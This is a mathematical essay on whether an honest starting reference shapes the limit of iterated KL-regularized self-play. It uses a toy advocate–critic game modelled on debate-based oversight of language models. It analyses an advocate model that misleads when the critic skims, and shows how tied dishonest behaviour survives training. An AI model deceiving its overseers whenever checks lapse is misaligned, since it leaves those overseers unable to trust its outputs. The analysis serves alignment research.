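# Whether an honest starting reference biases the limit of iterated reference replacement

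## What is iterated reference replacement, and what would it mean for an honest start to matter?

Iterated reference replacement is a method for training two opposing players towards an equilibrium of their game. A policy gives the probability of each action open to a player. Each player has a reference policy and incurs a penalty for moving away from it. The method solves the game with the penalty included, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Perolat, Munos and colleagues proposed it in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) to fix a known fault of self-play, in which the two learners' policies cycle without settling.

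Perolat and colleagues chose the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, as the first reference. A developer training a language model against a critic would more likely start with a model that already behaves honestly most of the time. Does that honest start affect the equilibrium at the end of the chain, or do the replacements gradually erase its effect?

### Zero-sum games and the Nash set

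In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A payoff matrix A describes the game. One player, the advocate, picks a row and the other, the critic, picks a column at the same time. The entry where they meet is the amount the advocate wins from the critic. If the advocate has policy x and the critic has policy y, the advocate's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the entries weighted by how often each row and column pair comes up. The advocate tries to maximize this number and the critic tries to minimize it.

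A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A zero-sum game can have many, but they all give the same payoff, which *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) defines as the value of the game. To see why, suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then xᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy, because x is a best reply to y, and x′ᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy′, because y′ is the critic's best reply to x′. So the advocate's payoff is at least as high in the first equilibrium as in the second. Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

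Equal payoff does not mean equal behaviour. Suppose an advocate can answer a question honestly or misleadingly, and a critic can check the answer carefully or skim it. The payoffs in this toy game are invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

| | Critic checks | Critic skims |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Advocate misleads | 0 | 1 |

If the critic ever skims, the advocate gets a higher payoff from misleading than from honesty, so it misleads. But the critic does better by checking an advocate who misleads, so in equilibrium the critic always checks. The advocate then gets a payoff of 0 from either action and has no reason to prefer one. Complete honesty, complete dishonesty, and every mixture of the two are therefore equilibrium policies here.

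The Nash set is the set of all equilibria of a game. In a zero-sum game it is convex, meaning that any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The set is therefore either a single point or a connected region with no holes. Leal (2026) points out in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* that people tend to treat algorithms for solving these games as interchangeable because each finds some equilibrium. When the Nash set has more than one member, the algorithm also determines which one is found, and an honest start could affect that choice.

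In some games, an honest start cannot affect whether the limit is honest. If a single entry in the toy game is changed so that misleading a careful critic lowers the advocate's payoff by 1 instead of 0, the advocate is honest with certainty in every equilibrium, although the critic may still skim up to half the time. Any chain that reaches an equilibrium therefore reaches an honest one, whatever its first reference.

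### The penalty and the regularized fixed point

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. When p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.37, and swapping them gives about 0.51. If q gives zero probability to an action that has positive probability under p, the divergence is infinite. The theory therefore requires references with full support, which give every available action a positive probability, however small.

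With references x_ref and y_ref, the game that the two players actually solve has the payoff

xᵀAy − τ KL(x‖x_ref) + τ KL(y‖y_ref)

τ is the regularization weight, which papers in this field also write as η or α. A large τ penalizes movement heavily, which keeps both players near their references. The critic's penalty has a plus sign because the critic is minimising.

The two penalties make the payoff strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularized fixed point. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the operation as a function that maps a pair of references to one new pair of policies. The new pair is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. According to *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026), its position depends on the original equilibrium, the reference and the size of the penalty.

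The solution has a simple form, which a little calculus delivers. Hold the critic's policy y fixed. The advocate maximises Σ xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ − τ Σ xᵢ log(xᵢ/x_ref,ᵢ), where (Ay)ᵢ is the payoff of action i against y, and its probabilities must sum to 1. At the maximum, (Ay)ᵢ − τ log(xᵢ/x_ref,ᵢ) has to be the same for every action, since otherwise the advocate could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. Rearranging gives

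xᵢ ∝ x_ref,ᵢ · exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to", with the total scaled to 1. The same form falls out of magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm of Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, at the point where its updates stop changing anything. The theory there covers non-uniform references too, which an honest reference has to be.

Now let the solution become the next reference. Writing x(k) and y(k) for the references after k replacements, one step of the chain is

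x(k+1) ∝ x(k) · exp(A y(k+1)/τ)

y(k+1) ∝ y(k) · exp(−Aᵀx(k+1)/τ)

Each player multiplies its old probability for each action by a factor that is larger the better the action does, then rescales the results to sum to one. The factor depends on the action's payoff against the opponent's new policy, not its old one, so the two equations have to be solved together.

In the toy game with τ = 1, suppose the advocate's first reference is honest with probability 0.90 and the critic's first reference skims half the time. Solving the two equations, the advocate is honest with probability 0.85 and the critic skims with probability 0.46. A second replacement gives 0.79 and 0.41. The critic is learning to check, but the advocate is becoming less honest because misleading still gives it a slight advantage against a critic who sometimes skims.

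### Regularized Nash Dynamics

The best-known form of the method is Regularized Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. It was developed because ordinary learning fails in many zero-sum games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player leans towards heads, the second learns to show tails, so the first moves to tails, the second moves to heads, and the cycle repeats.

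Perolat and colleagues studied this for Follow the Regularized Leader, a standard family of learning rules in which each player favours the actions with the best accumulated payoff. Despite its name, it leaves the game's rewards unchanged. When the game has an equilibrium with full support, they proved that learning in continuous time keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it has already been. This happens because the dynamics preserve volume, so a set of nearby starting points never shrinks onto an equilibrium, and because the trajectories stay within bounds. The average of all the policies played does approach an equilibrium, but averaging the policies of many neural networks is awkward, so it would be better if the current policy itself settled.

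R-NaD does it in three steps.

1. Transform the reward. If player i chooses action a and the opponent chooses b, player i receives

   rⁱ(a, b) − τ log(πⁱ(a)/μⁱ(a)) + τ log(π⁻ⁱ(b)/μ⁻ⁱ(b))

   where r is the original reward, π the current policies, μ the references, and −i means the opponent. A player loses reward for taking an action more often than its reference does, and collects the matching charge from its opponent, which keeps the game zero-sum. Averaged over both players' actions, this is exactly the KL-penalised payoff above.

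2. Let the dynamics settle. The players learn in the transformed game by a rule that raises the probability of actions that do better than the player's average. The penalty gives the dynamics a centre that pulls them in: the KL divergence from the regularized fixed point to the current policies keeps shrinking until they arrive.

3. Replace the reference. The fixed point becomes the new μ, and the procedure goes back to the first step.

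The third step separates R-NaD from simply training with a penalty. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference is guaranteed only to reach a regularized equilibrium, which a good opponent can still exploit. Resetting the reference yields a series of regularized games whose solutions approach an equilibrium of the original game, though this has been proved only under certain conditions.

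R-NaD became widely known through DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces from each other. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) reported in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon games platform and ranked third there. Ataraxos, a program described by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, has since surpassed that result, beating the most decorated human Stratego player by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Its training also relies on regularization, which starts strong and weakens as training proceeds.

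The DeepNash paper runs R-NaD on matching pennies with τ = 0.2 and a first reference in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. At the first fixed point, one player shows heads with probability 0.896 and the other with probability 0.263, so a single replacement has already moved the second player far from the start. The chain converges to the game's only equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time, so the extreme start does not affect the limit.

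### The advocate and critic as an oversight game

The toy game is a simplified version of a real training set-up. In debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided, one model answers and another argues against the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a language model on mathematics problems. A generator writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a weaker model acts as judge, voting eight times on whether the generator wins. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so if the generator gets six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards add up to 1 rather than 0, but this doesn't change the equilibria. The generator is rewarded for persuading the judge, whether with a correct solution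 or a convincing wrong one. The critic is rewarded for getting the judge to reject the solution, ideally by finding real errors. The paper provides an example of the game but not of the chain of reference replacements, because its training algorithm is proprietary.

In the worked examples, the advocate represents the model whose job is to persuade or to pass a check, and the critic represents the model whose job is to catch it out. Giving each only a few actions leaves out nearly everything about language, but it keeps each model's incentive and makes the equilibria computable.

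An honest reference is a first reference for the advocate that puts most of its probability on honest behaviour, like the 0.90 in the toy game. It should still have full support, meaning that it gives every action some positive probability. The chain only multiplies old probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero, and a fully honest reference would trivially stay honest whatever the payoffs. A language model's reference has full support because the softmax function at its output gives every possible next word some positive probability. The case of interest is therefore a start that is mostly honest but includes a little dishonesty that could grow.

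How much an honest start matters for oversight depends on the game the designers built. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires every equilibrium of a successful debate protocol to lead the answering model to correct answers on almost all questions. A protocol that met this standard would not need an honest start, as long as training reached an equilibrium. A protocol with both honest and dishonest equilibria would fail the standard, but it might still work in practice if training reliably reached an honest one. An honest first reference is an obvious way to try to make that happen.

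### Remembered or erased

One might expect the chain's limit to depend on its start. The toy game's Nash set has members at every level of honesty. If the references already form an equilibrium, neither player can raise its payoff by changing its policy, and changing incurs a penalty, so both keep their policies. An advocate who begins honest, against a critic who begins by always checking, therefore never changes. For starts outside the Nash set, Leal conjectures that the limit point, the pair of policies to which the chain converges, is the member of the set with the smallest KL divergence to the first reference (the KL projection of that reference onto the set). If the conjecture holds, a more honest start should, other things equal, lead to a more honest limit.

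The rival expectation is that repeated replacement erases the influence of the starting reference. After a hundred replacements, the penalty applies only to moving away from the hundredth solution, which may have drifted far from the honest reference. Each step is small and penalised, but the penalty doesn't track the total drift. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, calls it a natural worry that repeated resetting "washes a shaped anchor back to maximum entropy", that is, to the most evenly spread equilibrium. The fall from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.79 in the toy game looks like the start of a similar drift.

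Two replacements cannot settle the question, because both expectations allow for early drift. In the toy game, an advocate who starts at 0.50 is honest with probability 0.41 after one replacement, against 0.85 for one who starts at 0.90 with everything else the same. The gap is large, but nobody doubts that a start matters for a while. Comparing the limits would decide the question, provided that only the advocate's first reference changes and the game, the regularization weight and the critic's first reference stay fixed. If every start with full support leads to the same limit point, the effect of the start eventually disappears. If the limit point depends on the start, one can ask how much of the start remains and whether the part that remains is the honest part.

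For this test to be fair, the game needs equilibria that differ in how honest the advocate is. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so the result would always be "erased". The comparison also has to separate the first reference from the policy where the learning algorithm starts. In practice both are often the same network, so an effect of one can be mistaken for an effect of the other. In theory the algorithm's starting policy has no influence, because each regularized game has a single solution. But a real training run may stop before reaching that solution, and then the starting weights could also affect the result.

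## Does replacing the reference remove the old one?

Replacing the reference does not remove the old one, because each new reference is the previous one multiplied by a factor that depends on payoffs. After a hundred replacements, the current reference is the first one multiplied by a hundred such factors. The product of those factors shows how much the first reference still influences the current one.

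### Multiplying the updates together

The advocate's first two replacements are

x(1) ∝ x(0) · exp(A y(1)/τ)

x(2) ∝ x(1) · exp(A y(2)/τ)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

x(2) ∝ x(0) · exp((A y(1) + A y(2))/τ)

The rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1 multiplies every action by the same number, so it can wait until the end. After K replacements,

x(K) ∝ x(0) · exp(K A ȳ/τ), where ȳ = (y(1) + … + y(K))/K

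Here ȳ is the critic's average policy along the chain. This derivation uses only the update rule, so it holds for any payoff matrix and any number of replacements.

The intermediate references cancel, so the result has the same form as a single penalised reply, x ∝ x_ref · exp(Ay/τ), with ȳ as the opponent, x(0) as the reference and τ/K as the weight. This means x(K) is the policy the advocate would choose if it faced the critic's average policy once, with a penalty of weight τ/K for leaving the original reference. A hundred penalties therefore have the same effect as one penalty, at a hundredth of the weight, on the total drift from the start.

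The toy game from the previous section confirms this. The advantage of misleading over honesty is exactly the probability that the critic skims, which is 0.463 after the first replacement and 0.411 after the second. The advocate's starting odds of misleading against honesty are 1 to 9. Multiplying 1/9 by exp(0.463 + 0.411) gives new odds of 0.266, so the advocate is honest with probability 0.79, the same figure as before.

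A weight of τ/K falls to zero as K grows, which might suggest that the influence of the first reference falls to zero too. Writing the result as odds between two actions i and j shows when it does:

log(xᵢ(K)/xⱼ(K)) = log(xᵢ(0)/xⱼ(0)) + (K/τ) · [(Aȳ)ᵢ − (Aȳ)ⱼ]

The first term is the starting odds, and no replacement changes it. The second is action i's total payoff lead over action j along the chain, divided by τ. If the lead grows without limit, it eventually outweighs the starting odds. If the two actions always have equal payoffs, the second term is zero and the odds stay at their starting value. A penalty of vanishing weight therefore still breaks ties, including those between equilibria that differ in honesty but not in payoff.

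### One agent with a fixed reward

The cleanest case has no opponent. Suppose a single agent chooses among answers and answer i always earns the reward rᵢ. The average payoff along the chain is then just r, and the formula becomes

x(K) ∝ x(0) · exp(K r/τ)

One round at weight τ/K toward the original reference gives exactly the same policy as K rounds at weight τ with the reference replaced after each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this equivalence for language models, where practitioners call the replacements "reference resets". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same formula for resets that start from a pretrained base model.

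We can find the limit by dividing every term by exp(K r_max/τ), where r_max is the highest reward. The terms for the best-rewarded answers then equal their original probabilities x(0), while every other term is its original probability times exp(−K(r_max − rᵢ)/τ), which goes to zero as K grows. Normalizing gives the first reference conditioned on the best-rewarded answers, so their probabilities sum to 1 and keep their original proportions.

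Suppose an honest answer and a deceptive answer both earn 1 and a useless answer earns 0. The first reference gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and τ = 1.

| Replacements | Honest | Deceptive | Useless | Honest : deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 6 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 6 : 1 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 6 : 1 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.142 | 0.003 | 6 : 1 |
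| Limit | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 6 : 1 |

The odds of an honest answer over a deceptive one stay at 6 to 1 through every replacement, as long as the two answers earn exactly the same reward. Deception still becomes more common, rising from 10% to about 14%, because these two answers split the probability that the useless one loses. If deception earned even a small extra reward, it would eventually overturn any starting odds.

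The value of τ affects how fast the agent approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With τ = 10, the agent needs fifty replacements to get as far as it does in five with τ = 1. A single round at τ = 1 with no replacement leaves the useless answer at 0.136 however long training runs. This is a one-player version of the contrast that Holeček and Lisý draw between fixed and reset references. On this account, resetting is useful because it lets many small, heavily penalised moves add up to a large one, not because it makes the agent forget the starting reference.

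Huang and colleagues also bound how quickly the reward approaches its maximum. For a single prompt, the shortfall after K exact replacements is at most (τ/K) · log(1/p), where p is the probability of the best-rewarded answers under the first reference. In the example p is 0.7, so the bound after five replacements is 0.071, while the actual shortfall is 0.003.

The limit is also the KL projection of the first reference onto the set of optimal policies. Let p be any policy that uses only the honest and deceptive answers, and write x* for the limit. On those two answers x(0) equals 0.7 · x*, so

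KL(p‖x(0)) = KL(p‖x*) + log(1/0.7)

The last term is the same for every p, and KL(p‖x*) is zero only when p is x*. The limit x* therefore has the smallest divergence from the starting reference, 0.357. Complete honesty is also optimal, but its divergence is 0.511, so the chain does not converge to it. Starting from an honest reference that includes some deception produces an agent that sometimes deceives.

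When rewards are 0 or 1, as when a program checks whether an answer is correct, the limit is the first reference restricted to correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this same distribution in a training penalty, penalising the divergence between it and the current policy restricted to correct answers. An exactly solved chain would incur no penalty at any step, because it never changes the odds among correct answers.

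Real training doesn't solve any step exactly. Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence on a billion-parameter model that they trained to summarise Reddit posts. One run used a penalty weight of 0.3 with resets, and the other used 0.06 and kept its original reference. Under the formula, the two should match after five rounds. Their training rewards were roughly equal, but a second reward model, standing in for true quality, scored the run with resets much higher. The formula describes the optimum of each round, and these runs evidently reached different policies with similar training reward.

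The algebra above treats a whole answer as one action, but language models choose an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some methods apply the update to each token, using its advantage, which is how much better the token does than the policy's average from that point on. Zhang (2026) shows in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that these token updates multiply to the whole-answer update only if the rescaling constants along the way come to the same total for every answer. Otherwise the odds between two equally rewarded answers can shift, even when the model solves every step perfectly.

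### The same result in linear programming

Mathematicians in optimisation knew a more general version long before anyone trained a language model this way. A linear program maximises a linear function, such as expected reward, over a region defined by linear equations and inequalities. The single agent's problem is a simple example, with expected reward Σ rᵢxᵢ and probabilities xᵢ that must be non-negative and sum to 1.

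The proximal point method solves such a program in stages. Each stage maximises the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's solution, which is the chain under another name. The penalty is often a Bregman distance. To construct one, take a convex function φ, draw its tangent at y, and measure how far φ lies above that tangent at x:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y) · (x − y)

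The Bregman divergence between two policies is the KL divergence when φ(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ and the squared Euclidean distance when φ(x) = Σ xᵢ².

The central path is a curve that involves no replacement at all. Fix one starting point, penalise distance from it with weight μ, and solve the problem once for each μ. As μ falls from very large to nearly zero, the solutions trace a curve from the starting point to an optimum. Iusem, Svaiter and Cruz Neto (1999), in *Central paths, generalized proximal point methods, and Cauchy trajectories in Riemannian manifolds*, proved that for linear programs every proximal point iterate lies on this curve. Cruz Neto, Ferreira and colleagues (2003), in *Dual Convergence of the Proximal Point Method with Bregman Distances*, give the exact position. If the stages use weights λ₁, …, λ_K, the last iterate is the central-path point with weight

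μ = 1/(1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_K)

For a constant weight λ this is λ/K, as in the single-agent formula.

The proof relies on a cancellation like the one above. The derivative of D(x, y) with respect to x is ∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y). At the solution of each stage, λ times this difference balances the slope of the objective, apart from adjustments for the constraints. In a linear program, the slope is the same everywhere. Adding the conditions for K stages therefore gives K times this slope on one side and λ(∇φ(x(K)) − ∇φ(x(0))) on the other, because each intermediate point appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The adjustments for the constraints add up to another permissible adjustment. Dividing by K gives the condition for a single stage that starts at x(0) with weight λ/K.

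This covers cases that the exponential formula doesn't, such as an agent that must also keep its average cost at a set level. It also identifies the limit. For the KL divergence, Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024) prove in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* that the central path ends at the optimum with the smallest KL divergence from the start, and that it approaches this point exponentially fast even when there are many optima. The central path is also the route of a continuous-time learning process, which at time t has reached the path's point of weight 1/t. A chain with K replacements of weight τ lands exactly where that process is at time K/τ, so it follows the same route whether it takes a few large steps or many small ones.

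*Central Paths in Semidefinite Programming, Generalized Proximal Point Method and Cauchy Trajectories* (2006) extends this result to semidefinite programs, in which the unknown is a matrix. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a wider family of penalties and applies the central-path argument to problems in which an agent makes a series of decisions.

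### What a second player changes

With a critic in the game, the slope is no longer constant. The advocate's payoffs are Ay(k), and y(k) changes at every replacement. The multiplied-out formula remains true for each player:

- x(K) is the advocate's best reply to ȳ, with a penalty of weight τ/K toward x(0).
- y(K) is the critic's best reply to x̄, the advocate's average policy, with a penalty of weight τ/K toward y(0).

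In one round at weight τ/K from the original references, each player's policy must instead be the best penalised reply to the other's policy in the same solution. The chain's final pair meets that requirement only if replying to the opponent's average policy is the same as replying to its final one. This is always true with a fixed reward but generally not with a moving opponent, so K replacements are then generally not equivalent to one round with a weaker penalty.

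In the toy game, the results of the two procedures quickly diverge. The table compares the chain at τ = 1 with a single round at weight 1/K. Both begin with an advocate who is honest with probability 0.9 and a critic who skims half the time. The figures are numerical solutions of the two players' equations.

| K | Chain: honest | Chain: average skimming | Single round: honest | Single round: skimming |
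|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.463 | 0.850 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.790 | 0.437 | 0.801 | 0.402 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.341 | 0.748 | 0.221 |

After five replacements, the chain's advocate is honest 62% of the time, compared with 75% in the single round, although the first reference and its effective weight are the same in both. The difference comes entirely from the critic. In the single round, the advocate faces a critic who skims 22% of the time. In the chain, it in effect responds to a critic who skims 34% of the time, because the average includes the early rounds, when the critic had barely begun to check. No equilibrium uses skimming, but the critic still skims early in the chain, and the payoff the advocate earned by misleading it then stays in the advocate's total.

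The central-path result does not restore the equivalence for zero-sum games, even though such a game can be written as a linear program. The program's only variables are the advocate's policy and the payoff it can guarantee, whereas the chain penalises both the advocate and the critic for moving, so the chain is not the proximal point method for that program. In a game, the first reference stays in the formula with its starting odds intact, but the formula also contains a record of every policy the opponent has played, and where the chain ends depends on both.

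## How much honesty is guaranteed to survive in a zero-sum game?

In the toy game, five replacements lower the advocate's honesty from 0.90 to 0.62. We can't tell from the chain's formula where the fall stops. In a zero-sum game, though, each replacement brings the two policies closer to every equilibrium, including the honest ones, which limits how much honesty the chain can lose.

### Every replacement moves closer to every equilibrium

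Write z = (x, y) for a pair of policies and add up the two players' divergences:

KL(z*‖z) = KL(x*‖x) + KL(y*‖y)

Let z_old be the current references, with full support, z_new the regularized fixed point they produce, and z* = (x*, y*) any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Then

KL(z*‖z_old) ≥ KL(z*‖z_new) + KL(z_new‖z_old)

The proof has three steps.

1. Any three policies p, q and r satisfy the three-point identity

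   KL(p‖r) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖r) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(qᵢ/rᵢ)

Writing out the logarithms confirms it. With p = x*, q = x_new and r = x_old, this is the advocate's half of the inequality plus a remainder, which is the last sum.

2. The optimality condition for the fixed point turns that remainder into payoffs. By the update rule, log(x_new,ᵢ/x_old,ᵢ) equals (A y_new)ᵢ/τ minus a constant. The constant drops out because x* and x_new both sum to 1. The advocate's remainder is therefore (x* − x_new)ᵀA y_new/τ, and the critic's is x_newᵀA(y_new − y*)/τ.

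3. Because the game is zero-sum, the term x_newᵀA y_new appears once with each sign and cancels when the remainders are added. What is left is

   (x*ᵀA y_new − x_newᵀA y*)/τ

An equilibrium advocate wins at least the value of the game against any critic, and an equilibrium critic concedes at most the value to any advocate. The difference is therefore never negative, which proves the inequality.

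Yu and colleagues prove this for general Bregman penalties in the first lemma of *NashPG*. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2024) contains a parallel lemma for monotone games, which include two-player zero-sum games and some games with more players.

In one equilibrium of the toy game, the advocate is always honest and the critic always checks. The divergence from that equilibrium to the current policies is −log(P(honest) · P(checks)), so by the inequality, the product of the two probabilities can never fall. The figures below are numerical solutions for τ = 1.

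| Replacements | Advocate honest | Critic checks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.537 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 0.790 | 0.589 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.793 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.528 | 0.973 | 0.514 |
| Limit | 0.517 | 1 | 0.517 |

The advocate's honesty falls throughout, but the critic's checking rises by more than enough to offset it. Once the critic checks every time, the product of the two equals the advocate's honesty, which can't fall any further.

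### Why the chain settles on one equilibrium

Adding up the inequality over the whole chain gives

Σ KL(z(k+1)‖z(k)) ≤ KL(z*‖z(0))

The right-hand side is finite, so the steps must shrink to zero. Shrinking steps alone don't guarantee convergence, since a chain could still wander around the Nash set forever. The inequality rules this out because it holds for every equilibrium simultaneously.

The policies lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of the chain converges to a pair ẑ. Suppose ẑ is an equilibrium. Then the inequality applies to ẑ, so KL(ẑ‖z(k)) never rises. Since it converges to zero along the subsequence and never rises, it converges to zero along the whole chain, which therefore converges to ẑ.

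The remaining step is to show that ẑ is an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues prove this for games with at least one full-support equilibrium. The divergence from that equilibrium keeps the chain away from the edge of the policy space, where some action has probability zero. Since the steps vanish, a replacement leaves ẑ unchanged, and away from the edge only equilibria have that property. Their theorem doesn't require the equilibrium to be unique. Abe and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the same way, assuming that each regularized game is solved exactly.

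Yu and colleagues' theorem does not cover the toy game, because the game's critic never skims in equilibrium. They acknowledge that with a KL penalty, all of a game's equilibria may lie on the edge, where some action has zero probability. The last step fails there because a replacement keeps any action at zero where it is, so any pair of pure policies stays unchanged, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

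A longer derivation covers these games too, for any start with full support. It uses the payoff differences left over in step 3 of the proof, whose sum along the chain is also finite, at most τ · KL(z*‖z(0)). By strict complementarity, a standard theorem of linear programming, there is an equilibrium z* against which every action that no equilibrium uses does worse than the value of the game by at least some δ > 0. Whenever a player gives such an action probability q, this adds at least δq to the sum. The total probability that the players give to these actions over the chain is therefore at most τ · KL(z*‖z(0))/δ.

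The rest follows in three steps.

1. The pair ẑ uses exactly the actions that equilibria use. The others die out, and none of these can, because KL(z*‖z(k)) would then become infinite. Against the opponent's policy in ẑ, all of a player's surviving actions earn the value of the game, since otherwise their odds would keep changing.
2. The inequality then holds for ẑ up to an error proportional to the probability of the dying actions. The errors have a finite sum, so KL(ẑ‖z(k)) still settles down, and it settles at zero.
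3. If a dying action did better than the value against ẑ, its probability would eventually grow at every replacement. It doesn't, so no action improves on ẑ, and ẑ is an equilibrium.

In the toy game, an equilibrium advocate who is honest half the time gives δ = 0.5 and a bound of 2.41 on the critic's total skimming. The actual total is 2.13. This is also the advocate's total payoff advantage from misleading over honesty, so the odds of misleading against honesty rise from 1/9 to a limit of 1/9 · exp(2.13), or about 0.94. Because the total advantage is finite, the starting odds still affect the limit.

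For some penalties outside the Bregman family, such as KL with its two arguments swapped, Abe and colleagues prove only that the chain approaches the set of Nash equilibria, which leaves open whether it settles on one of them. For a squared-distance penalty, they also show that the remaining incentive to deviate shrinks at least as fast as ln T/√T, where T is the number of individual learning updates. Yu and colleagues leave a comparable bound for their method to future work.

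### A floor under honesty

Let H be a set of honest actions, and suppose every mixture of them is an equilibrium policy for the advocate. Let y* be any equilibrium policy for the critic. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other, so every mixture of actions in H forms an equilibrium with y*. Let h(0) be the probability of H under the first reference and h(∞) be its probability in the limit.

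Let p be the first reference conditioned on H. Two facts about divergence are enough to derive the floor:

- KL(p‖x(0)) = log(1/h(0)), by the same calculation as for the single agent.
- Any policy that uses only H has a divergence of at least log(1/h(∞)) to the limit x(∞).

Since (p, y*) is an equilibrium, its divergence to the chain never rises, which gives

log(1/h(∞)) ≤ KL(p‖x(∞)) ≤ log(1/h(0)) + KL(y*‖y(0))

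and therefore

h(∞) ≥ h(0) · exp(−KL(y*‖y(0)))

The same floor holds after any number of replacements and for any τ. In the toy game, H starts at 0.9 and the critic starts by checking half the time. Checking is the critic's equilibrium reply, so the divergence KL(y*‖y(0)) is log 2 and the floor is 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45.

With τ = 1 the chain ends at 0.517, above that. With a larger τ it ends closer to 0.45. In this game the product in the table rises only through the divergences between successive references. If τ is ten times larger, the chain takes about ten times as many replacements, but each has about a hundredth of the divergence, so the total rise is about a tenth as large. As τ grows, the limit tends to 0.45, so no higher floor could hold for every τ.

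The critic's starting point matters as much as the advocate's. Raising the advocate's initial honesty from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the floor only from 0.45 to 0.495, while raising the critic's initial checking from 0.5 to 0.9 instead lifts it to 0.81. A developer who makes the advocate honest but leaves the critic untrained gets a weak guarantee.

The floor can become too low to be useful when the critic has many possible replies. If only one of them is an equilibrium reply and it starts with probability 0.001, the guarantee for the advocate is 0.0009. The floor is higher if many replies amount to the same careful check and every mixture of them is an equilibrium policy. Then y* can be the critic's first reference conditioned on that group, and the factor is the group's total starting probability.

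Long tasks weaken the guarantee in a similar way. Yu and colleagues' theorem covers games with many moves by treating a complete plan, which specifies a choice for every situation, as a single action. If the first reference makes each choice independently and is honest 99% of the time, a plan with ten choices is honest throughout with probability 0.90. With a thousand choices, that probability falls to about 0.00004, and the floor on fully honest plans is calculated from that probability.

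Some games have no fully honest equilibrium, but they may have a mostly honest one. Grouping the actions into honest and dishonest can only lower a divergence, so if x* is honest with probability q, the limit must satisfy

q log(q/h(∞)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − h(∞))) ≤ KL(z*‖z(0))

If the equilibrium is honest 80% of the time and the starting divergence is 0.2, the limit is honest at least 49% of the time. Such lower bounds don't apply if honesty is only nearly an equilibrium because dishonesty has a slightly higher payoff.

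### Tied dishonest actions survive too

The argument for the floor does not depend on the actions in H being honest. In the toy game, misleading is also an equilibrium policy and starts with probability 0.1, so its limit probability is at least 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05. The advocate's final probability of honesty therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95, whatever the value of τ.

More generally, if the chain starts with full support, its limit gives positive probability to every action that some equilibrium uses. KL(z*‖z(0)) is finite for every equilibrium z*, and the divergence never rises along the chain, so it is still finite at the limit. It would be infinite if the limit gave zero probability to an action that z* uses. An honest start can therefore make tied dishonesty rare but can't eliminate it. This argument doesn't determine which of the eligible equilibria the chain reaches. *Unregularized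 Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025) proves a matching fact about the KL projection: if some equilibrium uses every action, the projection of any full-support policy onto the Nash set also uses every action.

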